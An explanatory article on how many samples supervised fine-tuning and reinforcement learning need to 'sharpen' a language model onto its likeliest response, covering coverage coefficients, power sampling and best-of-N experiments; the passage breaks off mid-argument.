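# How many samples reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning need to sharpen a language model, and what exploration adds

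## How a model is fine-tuned on its own outputs, and how samples are counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling routine picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the response ends. Because the picks are random, a hundred runs on the same maths problem can yield a hundred different responses, and often only some of them reach the right answer.

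Developers can make such a model more reliable by training it on its own responses. One method, a form of supervised fine-tuning, is to sample a batch of responses and train the model to imitate the best ones. Another is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses and raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Both methods need sampled responses, and it is not obvious which needs fewer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) formalize the comparison in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* so that results about it can be proved.

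Their unit is the whole response, not the token. Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response, and π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives y in reply to x. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and it may already have had earlier rounds of training. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion.

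### Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the responses in a list of prompt-response pairs more probable given their prompts. The objective is to maximise the sum of log π(y_i | x_i) over the pairs, where π is the model, x_i is a prompt and y_i is its response. The procedure is the same whether the responses come from people, a stronger model or the model itself.

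Best-of-N improves a model's responses without training it, by generating N responses to a prompt, scoring them, and returning the one with the highest score. Every answer therefore requires generating N responses. Fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring responses moves this extra sampling to training, after which, ideally, a single response is as good as the best of N. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this combination rejection sampling. The model is fine-tuned on the best response to each prompt, and Lambert reports that successful implementations generate 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

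Reinforcement learning does not need a fixed list of good responses. It needs a reward r(x, y), a number for each response, and it looks for a model whose responses earn a high reward on average. With language models, developers have usually subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here E_π is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the new model π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_base(y | x). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows when the new model often gives responses that the base model rarely gives. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the base model, even when moving further would increase reward. Lambert reports that developers of many recent reasoning models have dropped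 the penalty as their training runs grew longer and their rewards became harder to exploit. The penalty remains in the theory below because β determines how far the training goes there.

### Why a model can improve on its own outputs

When no person, answer key or stronger model supplies the scores, training can't give a model new information. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that processing a model's own samples cannot create information that was not already in the model. Huang and colleagues accept this and argue that the gain from training is computational. Similarly, the printed digits of a sudoku already determine its solution, so solving it adds no information, but the completed grid lets a reader look up any digit without working it out. Checking a completed grid is also much quicker than completing one.

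Language models have a similar gap between checking a response and finding one. To check a response, Huang and colleagues use a self-reward, a score computed from the base model alone. Their framework allows many such scores, including the model's own rating of its answer when prompted for one, but they prove their theorems for the simplest, the log-probability log π_base(y | x). This score takes little compute, since it only requires running the model on the response and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The response with the highest self-reward is the one the base model is most likely to produce, written y*. Whether y* is also correct is an empirical question.

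Finding y* can be much harder than scoring it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^H responses of length H, far too many to list. Huang and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard in the worst case, so an algorithm that was fast for every model would also quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The proof concerns a simple kind of token-by-token model for which drawing and scoring a response are both fast. A worst case is weak evidence about the models people use. The difficulty also disappears if the base model gives y* with reasonable probability, since a modest number of draws will then include y* and scoring them will identify it.

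Sharpening is any training that moves a model's probability onto the responses with the highest self-reward. SFT-Sharpening samples candidate responses from the base model, selects the best of N by self-reward, and trains on the selected responses with supervised fine-tuning. RLHF-Sharpening replaces r in the penalised objective above with the self-reward. It is named after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which popularised that objective, but it uses no human feedback.

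With this reward the objective has an exact solution. Substitute log π_base for r and collect terms, and the quantity to maximise becomes

−β · E_π[ log π(y | x) − (1 + 1/β) · log π_base(y | x) ]

Up to a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution obtained by raising each response's base probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaling the results to sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimal π is this rescaled distribution. Setting β = 1 squares each base probability before rescaling. As β falls towards zero, all the probability concentrates on y*.

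Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, tried this target on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. They used a slow sampling procedure to draw responses to 500 training problems approximately from the model's distribution raised to the fourth power. Then they fine-tuned the model on those responses without checking any answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 50.8% to 64.3% under ordinary sampling.

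That is a large gain for a procedure with no outside information, though part of it is possible without training. Tomihari and Sato got 68.3% from the untrained model just by lowering its temperature, which makes decoding favour the more probable tokens at each step. The fine-tuned model scored 72.2% at the same temperature, so training still added about four points. It also slightly beat the slow sampler, which scored 71.4%, and used far less compute per answer.

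### What counts as a sharpened model

To compare methods one needs a finishing line. Huang and colleagues define a model as (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a share ε of prompts, it places at least 1 − δ of its probability on the likeliest response. In symbols, with prompts x drawn from a fixed distribution,

P_x[ π(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the trained model must give y* at least 60% of the time on at least nine prompts in ten, and it may do anything on the rest. The target y* is the most likely response under the base model, so it does not change during training. If several responses tie for most likely, the 60% applies to their combined probability. Huang and colleagues also work out a looser version that accepts any response whose probability under the base model is within a chosen fraction of the highest.

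If the target response y* is unique and the trained model gives it with probability above 1/2, greedy decoding returns y* every time. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step instead of sampling one at random. A model that gives y* 60% of the time therefore needs no further training in this setting.

If the model gives y* a probability above 1/2, greedy decoding produces y*. The probability of y* is the product of its token probabilities. None of these is larger than 1, so each is at least as large as the product and therefore also exceeds 1/2. This makes the first token of y* more likely than any other token at the first step, so greedy decoding picks it. The text so far then agrees with y*, and the same argument applies to each later token.

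So with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, a user who switches to greedy decoding gets y* on at least nine prompts in ten. Lowering δ from 0.4 to 0.01 would not help that user, so Huang and colleagues treat δ as a constant and are not much concerned with how their bounds depend on it. The dependence on ε matters more, because greedy decoding is not guaranteed to return y* on prompts where the model gives it a probability below 1 − δ.

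The guarantee fails when the most likely response has probability below 1/2, as a two-token example shows. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is C or D with equal probability; after B, it is always C. The possible responses are then AC with probability 0.3, AD with probability 0.3 and BC with probability 0.4. BC is the most likely, but greedy decoding starts with A and so cannot produce it. If the first-token probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead, BC has probability 0.49 and greedy decoding still misses it, so the threshold of 1/2 cannot be lowered.

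The same example shows why a lower temperature is no substitute for sharpening. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 amounts to raising each token's probability to the fourth power and rescaling at every step. Raising whole responses to the fourth power, which is what the penalised objective does at β = 1/3, has the opposite effect on BC:

| Response | Base model | Fourth power at each token | Fourth power of the whole response |
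|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| AD | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| BC | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Sharpening token by token boosts A further, because A is more probable than B and the calculation ignores how A's probability splits afterwards. Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that, among tokens of similar probability, sharpening whole responses gives more weight than temperature does to those with concentrated continuations. No adjustment based only on the next token's probabilities can reproduce this in general. In the last column, BC's probability exceeds 1/2, so greedy decoding on that distribution would find it.

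### Counting the samples

The definition of a sharpened model describes only the final model, so it does not determine how many samples training needs. Someone with the base model's weights and unlimited computing time could work out y* for every prompt without drawing any samples. To make samples necessary, Huang and colleagues use a sample-and-evaluate framework, in which the learner (the training algorithm) can access the base model only through queries. It draws n prompts, draws N responses to each from the base model, and observes the probability π_base(y | x) of each response. The sample complexity is the total number of responses, m = n · N.

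A total of m = 50,000 responses could be 50 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or two responses to each of 25,000. SFT-Sharpening uses the first kind of split because best-of-N needs many candidates for the same prompt. The basic version of RLHF-Sharpening that Huang and colleagues analyse uses pairs of responses, so it spreads the total over many more prompts.

If the base model gives y* with probability p, then N draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN), so ln(1/ρ)/p draws are enough to produce y* with probability at least 1 − ρ. The learner does not have to recognise y* in advance, because y* is by definition the response with the highest score. For a 95% chance of success, it needs about 300 draws when p = 0.01 and about three million when p = 0.000001. The number of draws needed per prompt grows as 1/p, and the average of 1/p over prompts, the coverage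 coefficient, appears in most of the bounds.

Two variants relax the framework's rules. In the adaptive variant, the learner decides for each prompt when to stop drawing samples, so it can draw fewer when a high-probability response appears early. The total number of samples is then random, and the theorems bound its average. In the variant with deliberate exploration, the learner can query the base model's probability of any response, including responses the base model did not produce.

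Huang and colleagues use m as a proxy for the amount of computation. It is a lower bound on the running time of any method that works within these rules, but the bound can be loose. It excludes gradient steps, the small weight updates that make up training, so a second pass over stored responses adds nothing to m. It also excludes the time needed to find the best model in a class. The theorems assume that the learner optimises exactly over a given set of candidate models, whereas in practice developers train a neural network until its loss is low and hope that this is close enough. Finally, m counts a response of ten tokens the same as one of ten thousand.

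These omissions affect the two routes unequally. Lambert writes that supervised fine-tuning on instructions normally takes one or two passes over the data, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers takes hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. When those passes draw new responses, the count includes the responses but not the updates that follow. Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning requires a far larger investment in infrastructure, so a method with a smaller m could still cost more.

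With ε and δ fixed, we can ask two precise questions about m. The first is how the required m grows as the probability of the most likely response falls, if every response must come from the base model as it was before training. The second is how much smaller m can get if the learner chooses what to sample, either by drawing from the model as training changes it or by steering towards responses it has not yet tested.

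## Whether a model's likeliest answer is the correct one

The sharpening theorems are about how many samples it takes to make a model give its likeliest response, y*. No theorem guarantees that y* contains the correct answer, and Huang and colleagues describe the usefulness of y* as a tacit assumption of their framework. If y* is wrong, a more efficient method needs fewer samples to make the model give that wrong answer reliably.

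One reason to expect the assumption to hold is that a problem usually has many wrong answers, so each may be rare. But a correct solution can also be written in many ways, and a response's likelihood is that of one exact wording, so each correct response may be rare too.

### How the likeliest response can be wrong

Suppose a model can produce 100 correct derivations for a maths problem, each with probability 0.5%. They all end in the same answer, so a single sample is right half the time. One wrong derivation has probability 2%. The remaining 48% is spread over 4,800 wrong responses with probability 0.01% each, each ending in a different answer.

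The likeliest response is the wrong derivation, which has a probability of 2%. A perfectly sharpened model would give it every time, so accuracy would fall from 50% to zero. A majority vote over final answers would be right, because about 25 of 50 samples would reach the correct answer and about one would reach the wrong derivation's answer.

In this example, best-of-N by likelihood becomes more accurate over the first few draws and then less accurate as N grows. It picks a correct derivation if the sample contains at least one and does not contain the 2% response, which happens with probability 0.98^N − 0.48^N. That is 50% for one draw, 88% for five, 82% for ten, 36% for fifty and close to zero for 300. A few draws usually include a correct derivation, which outscores the rare, scattered errors. But a larger sample is more likely to include the 2% response, which is wrong and outscores everything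 else. So a gain at small N does not show that y* is correct.

### Three self-rewards

Huang and colleagues tried three self-rewards, including log-likelihood, the one used in their theorems. Adding tokens to a response can't raise its log-likelihood, because no token's log-probability is above zero. A 20-token guess with a probability of 0.7 per token scores −7.1, higher than the −10.5 for a 100-token derivation with a probability of 0.9 per token.

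Length-normalised log-likelihood divides the sum by the number of tokens. The guess then scores −0.36 and the derivation −0.11, so the derivation ranks higher. Normalising would not help in the example with 100 derivations if all the responses had the same length, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

Majority vote scores a response by how often its final answer appears among the samples. With enough samples, this approximates the total probability of every response that ends in that answer:

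r(y) = Σ π_base(y′ | x), summed over all y′ with the same final answer as y

In the example, this score is 50% for each correct derivation and 2% for the most likely response. Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays. It also fits the theory less well, because the learner would have to estimate an answer's total probability from many samples.

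### Best-of-50 on seven models

Huang and colleagues tested the three scores on seven models from 2023 and 2024, all weak by current standards: four small Phi models from Microsoft, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5. The six tasks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school-level word problems), ProntoQA (true-or-false logic questions), and college biology, physics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. For each of up to 256 questions per task, they drew 50 responses of at most 512 tokens at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest score.

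Choosing by likelihood beat a single ordinary sample in every case, but greedy decoding, which needs only one response, was harder to beat. In the ICLR version of the paper, best-of-50 by likelihood was more accurate than greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 pairs of model and task, where chance would give 21. Normalising the likelihood by length beat greedy decoding in 32 pairs, and majority voting did so in 40.

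Huang and colleagues report relative improvements over greedy accuracy. Converted into the percentage of problems solved, their MATH results are:

| Model | Greedy | Likelihood | Length-normalised | Majority vote | At least one of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 66 | 66 | 69 | 79 | 97 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68 | 74 | 68 | 81 | 97 |
| Phi-3-small | 72 | 72 | 74 | 85 | 98 |
| Phi-3-medium | 73 | 72 | 73 | 85 | 98 |
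| Mistral-7B | 23 | 29 | 30 | 40 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 54 | 61 | 68 | 94 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 76 | 96 |

The 50 responses nearly always included a correct one, so errors came mainly from choosing the wrong response. On the same samples from Phi-3-medium, majority voting scored 13 points higher than picking the most likely response.

Some of the other results are hard to interpret because greedy decoding scored close to or below what guessing would. The largest relative improvement from likelihood, 127%, was for Llama-3.2-3B on physics, where greedy decoding had scored 14.7%. Guessing gets 25% on four-option questions. On ProntoQA, greedy accuracy was between 47% and 59% for every model, and guessing gets 50%.

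In most cases accuracy levelled off by 10 or 20 draws, and in some it fell as the number of draws grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, were weak on the task, so their likelihoods carried little information about correctness. In other cases, choosing by likelihood selected short responses that left out the step-by-step working. On GSM8K, this lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 70% with greedy decoding to 62%. Length normalisation brought it back to 71%, and majority voting reached 83%.

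They also plotted the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses for four pairs of model and task. Correct responses were clearly more likely in every pair except Phi-3.5-mini on ProntoQA. However, these plots pool responses to different questions. Easy questions tend to have short solutions, which are more likely and more often correct. The pooled plots can therefore show a difference even if likelihood doesn't help choose between responses to the same question, which is all best-of-N uses it for.

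### Fine-tuning on the likeliest responses

For SFT-Sharpening, Huang and colleagues picked four pairs on which best-of-50 had looked promising. They fine-tuned each model on the likeliest of 50 responses to each prompt, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. Then they drew ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model and compared their accuracy with greedy decoding from the original. The figures are relative improvements over greedy accuracy, averaged over three runs:

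| Model and task | Best-of-50, no training | SFT-Sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 9.9% | 19.2 ± 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ProntoQA | 3.2% | 12.5 ± 1.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 4.1% | 1.8 ± 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 26.1% | 8.9 ± 5.6% |

All four improved, so training can store at least part of the benefit of best-of-N in the model. The sizes of the gains are less certain, partly because Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which biases the figures upwards. In two rows the fine-tuned model improved more than the best-of-50 procedure it was imitating, yet the training curves show Phi-3.5-mini falling short of best-of-50. The two columns probably don't share a set-up, so the difference between them would mean little. Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped sharply at the start of training and took about 90% of the run to recover, which Huang and colleagues attribute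 to poor tuning.

These experiments did not include RLHF-Sharpening, so they do not compare the two routes. Tomihari and Sato later tried reinforcement learning on a self-reward, using GRPO, a method that scores each response against others drawn for the same prompt. Their supervised fine-tuning had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 50.8% to 64.3%. With GRPO, the model finished between 49.5% and 52.2%, depending on β.

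The likelihood of the model's responses also rose much less under GRPO, so the optimisation probably stopped well short of its target. At β = 0.33, that target is in theory almost the same distribution that the supervised data came from. A result from one model and one training recipe is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, but it shows that two methods with nearly the same optimum can produce very different models in practice.

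### Sampling from a power of the base distribution

More recent work tests the premise without training, by sampling from the power distribution with exponent α = 1 + 1/β, which is RLHF-Sharpening's target. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced the sampler that Tomihari and Sato used to make their training data.

The sampler writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens and tries to revise the text ten times after each block. On each attempt, it picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there on. It then takes the ratio of the new version's likelihood to the old version's, raises it to the power α, and corrects for how readily the rewriting procedure produces each version. The sampler keeps the new version if the corrected ratio is at least one, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio. Given enough attempts, this produces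 samples from the power distribution. With ten attempts per block, the sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared the results with GRPO, which they trained with rewards for correct answers to MATH problems. Accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, was:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
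| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO without using any reference answers, which is good evidence that likelier answers are more often correct on problems of this kind. However, low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement and needs no extra tokens. The Phi comparison is less impressive than it looks, because GRPO barely improved that model on MATH500 and lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 21.3% to 13.4%.

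Tomihari and Sato's results on other models were mixed. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 41.0% to 70.6%, but it added only about six points for Phi-3.5-mini and four for a Llama model that had already had extensive post-training. On the multiple-choice science benchmark GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 10.0% to 27.7%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the gain may come largely from giving a usable answer at all.

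Methods that need less compute can do as well. Tomihari and Sato took four low-temperature samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept the one with the highest length-normalised likelihood. This gave 75.6% accuracy, against 71.4% for a single power sample. The sampler in *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same power distribution as Karan and Du's, runs 7 to 40 times faster, and matches or beats theirs in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

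It is also doubtful that the power distribution itself explains the gains. Karan and Du found that accuracy was highest at α = 4 but changed little above α = 2. Tomihari and Sato tried the limit of infinite α, in which the sampler accepts a rewrite only if it is more likely, and got 72.8%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) concludes that three samplers of this kind work as a likelihood-guided search and are largely insensitive to α. One of them estimates the value of a block of text by averaging over sampled continuations, but the terms differ so much in size that the single most likely continuation determines the result.

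A search with ten attempts per block will rarely reach y*, so these experiments support only the claim that responses somewhat more likely than a typical sample are more often correct, which is weaker than what the theorems require. In the example with 100 derivations, y* is wrong even though this weaker claim is true.

### When likelihood stops being a guide

Tomihari and Sato prove a formula for how a small increase in α changes the average of any reward: the rate of change is the covariance between that reward and the log-probability, both measured under the current power distribution. If responses are simply right or wrong, and a is the current accuracy on a prompt, the formula becomes

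rate of change of accuracy = a(1 − a) · (average log-probability of right responses − average log-probability of wrong ones)

Sharpening thus helps as long as the right responses have a higher average log-probability than the wrong ones, and the averages change as α rises. In the example, the right responses all have a log-probability of −5.3. The wrong ones average −9.0 at α = 1, because most of them are very rare, so accuracy rises. By α = 2, the 2% derivation holds most of the wrong responses' probability, which raises their average to −4.5. Accuracy peaks at about 86% near α = 1.8, then falls to 61% at α = 3 and 28% at α = 4.

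The factor a(1 − a) also shows why a weak model gains little. It is 0.25 when the model is right half the time, about 0.01 when it is right one time in a hundred, and zero when it is never right. As a control, Tomihari and Sato ran power sampling on a model with random weights, and the likelihood of its responses rose but its accuracy stayed at zero.

Both difficulties arise on hard problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's power sampler on newer models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, it beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points for all three base models. It gave no consistent gain on AIME, a much harder competition with 30 problems a year in their test. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 20.0% with greedy decoding, and 20.4% and 23.3% on the 2025 problems. Tomihari and Sato did see a rise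 on AIME 2024, from 7.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 13.3% is only four problems out of 30.

Zhang and colleagues also found that power sampling nearly doubled the share of AIME responses without a final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a model has written the same line several times, writing it again barely lowers the likelihood of the response, whereas a new step in an argument lowers it much more.

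When the right answer's probability is spread over many derivations, adding up their probabilities before sharpening helps. *ReSight-SMC* (2026) squares the probability of each response, adds up the results for each final answer, and squares the totals. In the example, this gives the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 28% for raising the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) takes a related approach. It rescales likelihoods within each problem, then takes a vote in which likelier responses count for more. Some such rescaling matters because, with raw weights matching α = 4, the 2% derivation in the example would outweigh all 100 correct ones combined.

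Pooling cannot help when the model's most common answer is wrong. No other way of combining the model's own probabilities helps either, so the correction has to come from outside, for example from a reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with such a reward, and its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then replaced the untrained base model's next token with the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This alone raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a small number of tokens that the base model did not rank first, and power sampling had not produced an equivalent.

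## Coverage: how often the base model already gives the answer

If the base model gives the likeliest response, y*, with probability p, a learner waits 1/p draws for it on average. Huang and colleagues average this wait over prompts to get the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = E_x[ 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x) ]

A low coefficient means good coverage. It is 1 if the base model always gives y*, and close to the total number of possible responses if the base model spreads its probability almost evenly over them. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity the "policy condition number" and interpret it as a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own best response.

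### One target or every candidate model

C_cov concerns a single response per prompt. The theory of reinforcement learning also needs a measure for models that spread their probability over many responses. Huang and colleagues use a form of concentrability, which for any model π is

C_π = E_π[ π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ]

The average is over prompts and responses drawn from π, so the responses π gives most often count most. If π always gives y*, then π(y* | x) is 1 and the ratio is 1/π_base(y* | x). Averaging this ratio over prompts gives C_cov, so the two measures agree in this case.

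In general they can differ a lot. Take one prompt with four possible responses, which the base model gives with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Model π | Probabilities of the four responses | C_π |
|---|---|---|
| The base model itself | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 |
| Optimum of the penalised objective at β = 1 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Always the first response (y*) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
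| Always the fourth response | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 10 |

The second row describes the target model for RLHF-Sharpening. Huang and colleagues prove that its C_π is at most C_cov for every value of β.

The last row matters because a learner chooses its final model from a class Π of candidates. Huang and colleagues write C_conc for an upper limit on C_π across all models in the class. If the class includes the model that always gives the fourth response, C_conc is at least 10, although C_cov is only 2.5. The learner may have to rule that model out using samples from the base model, which contain few examples of the fourth response.

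For real language models, C_conc could be enormously larger than C_cov. If the model class is flexible enough to include a model that always prints one particular string of gibberish, C_conc is at least 1 divided by the base model's probability of that string. A large C_conc weakens the guarantee for the basic version of RLHF-Sharpening, whereas the guarantee for SFT-Sharpening depends on C_cov.

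### Coverage and the length of a response

Longer responses are usually harder to cover. If no token on the way to y* has a probability above a, then a y* of H tokens has a probability of at most a^H. If that is true of every prompt, C_cov is at least a^(−H). This lower limit grows quickly:

| Highest token probability, a | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10^45 | 4 × 10^457 |
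| 0.99 | 2.7 | 23,000 | 4 × 10^43 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |

Fu and colleagues use the same calculation to find the length at which C_cov equals the sample budget. For a = 0.9 and 50,000 samples, that length is 103 tokens, roughly a paragraph.

Uncertainty in real text is spread less evenly than this. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, cite the common observation that most tokens are easy to predict from the text before them and only a few are real choices. A 1,000-token response in which ten tokens have probability 0.6 and the rest have 0.9999 takes about 180 draws to appear. With thirty tokens at 0.6 instead of ten, it takes about five million. The number of uncertain choices therefore matters more than the number of tokens, though longer derivations tend to contain more uncertain choices.

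Huang and colleagues suggest that C_cov may be small on ordinary tasks because repeated sampling readily finds good responses. But that evidence concerns correct answers in any wording, not the specific response y*. In the earlier example with 100 correct derivations, a single draw is right half the time, but y* has a probability of 2% and takes 50 draws on average to appear.

The looser version of sharpening, which also accepts responses nearly as likely as y*, reduces this problem because its coverage coefficient uses the combined probability of all accepted responses. In that example, if a response only has to be a quarter as likely as y*, all 100 correct derivations are accepted along with the wrong one. Together, these 101 responses have a probability of 52%, so the coefficient falls from 50 to 1.9. However, the guarantee is weaker, because a model that always gave the wrong derivation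 would still count as sharpened.

### What the average hides

A few bad prompts can dominate C_cov. Suppose the base model gives y* with probability 0.5 on 99% of prompts and with probability one in a million on the other 1%. Then

C_cov = 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000

But seven draws are enough to find y* on 99.2% of the easy prompts, or 98.2% of all prompts. A learner that is allowed to fail on 2% of prompts can therefore ignore the hard ones and use seven draws per prompt instead of ten thousand.

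A guarantee based on C_cov alone can't reflect this. The proof for SFT-Sharpening uses Markov's inequality to show that at most a fraction C_cov/N of prompts need more than N draws on average to produce y*. If C_cov is 10,000, guaranteeing that this fraction is at most 2% requires an N of 500,000.

Chen and colleagues propose a finer measure that keeps the whole distribution. For a model π that one would like to match, their coverage profile is

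Cov_N(π ‖ π_base) = P[ π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ≥ N ], with y drawn from π

This is the share of π's responses that are at least N times rarer under the base model. Again, smaller is better. If π always gives y*, it is the share of prompts on which the base model needs N or more draws on average to produce y*. In the example above, that share is 1% for every N from 3 to a million and zero after that. C_cov is the area under the curve of this share plotted against N, and nearly all of that area comes from the range where the share is 1%.

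### Best-of-N, pass@k and measuring coverage

The profile is useful because it predicts how well best-of-N can do when responses are scored by an outside reward between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most 1/2, drawing 2M · ln(1/η) responses from the base model and keeping the best gives an average reward within Cov_M + η of π's. For example, if 2% of π's responses are at least 50 times rarer under the base model, keeping the best of about 460 draws gives a success rate within three percentage points of π's (M = 50, η = 0.01).

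They also prove a converse, that for any N, some reward exists on which best-of-N falls short of π by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof gives a reward of 1 only to responses that are at least 2N times as likely under π as under the base model. The average reward of π is then Cov_2N. A draw from the base model is at most 1/(2N) times as likely to be rewarded as a draw from π, so the average reward of best-of-N is at most half of Cov_2N.

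The converse, that best-of-N does badly when the profile is poor, requires a reward chosen to be difficult. On a real task, best-of-N can do well even when the profile looks poor, because many different derivations lead to the right answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also define a profile for final answers only, which is never larger than the one for whole responses and can be much smaller.

When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the average reward of best-of-k is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k draws solves. Researchers also use pass@k as a substitute for the coverage profile. *TailSFT* (2026) explains that coverage of the training data cannot be measured directly, because nobody knows how likely the process that produced the data is to give a particular response.

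Pass@k is imprecise for rare answers, even with many draws. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 1,024 draws per problem from a Qwen base model on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, but it solved one of them only once and another only three times. If the true success rate on a problem is one in 1,024, a fresh set of 1,024 draws will contain no correct response 37% of the time. A problem with no success in 1,024 draws could still have a success rate of 0.29%, or about one in 340 (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound), so this sample size can't clearly distinguish a problem the model cannot solve from one it solves once in 500 tries.

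There is some evidence that coverage also predicts the results of reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pre-training, and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Later checkpoints are probably better in many ways at once, though, which weakens this evidence.

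In theory, too, the coverage profile's consequences are less clear for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N, as *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) notes. That paper's analysis uses a different measure, the likelihood quantile. Chen and colleagues leave open the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning needs.

### How pre-training produces coverage

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The usual measure of progress is cross-entropy, the average of −log π̂(y | x) over responses y from the data, where π̂ is the model being trained. Up to a constant, this equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, which is the average log of the ratio of the data probability to the model probability. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of that ratio.

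A low average does limit the tail, but only weakly. The general inequality that Chen and colleagues start from is

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

If the KL divergence for a whole response is 5, guaranteeing a Cov_N of 10% this way requires an N of about 10^22. The KL divergence also tends to grow with response length, which weakens the guarantee further.

Their main theorem shows that training does better than this suggests. It assumes that the class of models contains the data distribution and that training finds the highest-likelihood model in the class. For simple classes, Cov_N then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The general bound has no explicit factor for response length, and part of it also shrinks as N grows. Training does better because every training example that is N times rarer under the model than under the data distribution lowers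 the model's log-likelihood by ln N, so a model with many such examples can't have the highest likelihood.

KL divergence can be infinite even when a model fails to cover only a small share of responses. Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the data distribution and the training set has 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the response never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The loss of coverage is only 0.1%, the response's share of the data distribution.

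Cross-entropy can also improve while coverage gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs. The training paths followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The model could not learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. Its KL divergence fell throughout the run, but coverage was best partway through and then worsened as the model favoured the majority rule. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did.

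Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. Compare a model that follows each rule half the time with one that follows the majority rule 90% of the time, when neither can tell the graphs apart:

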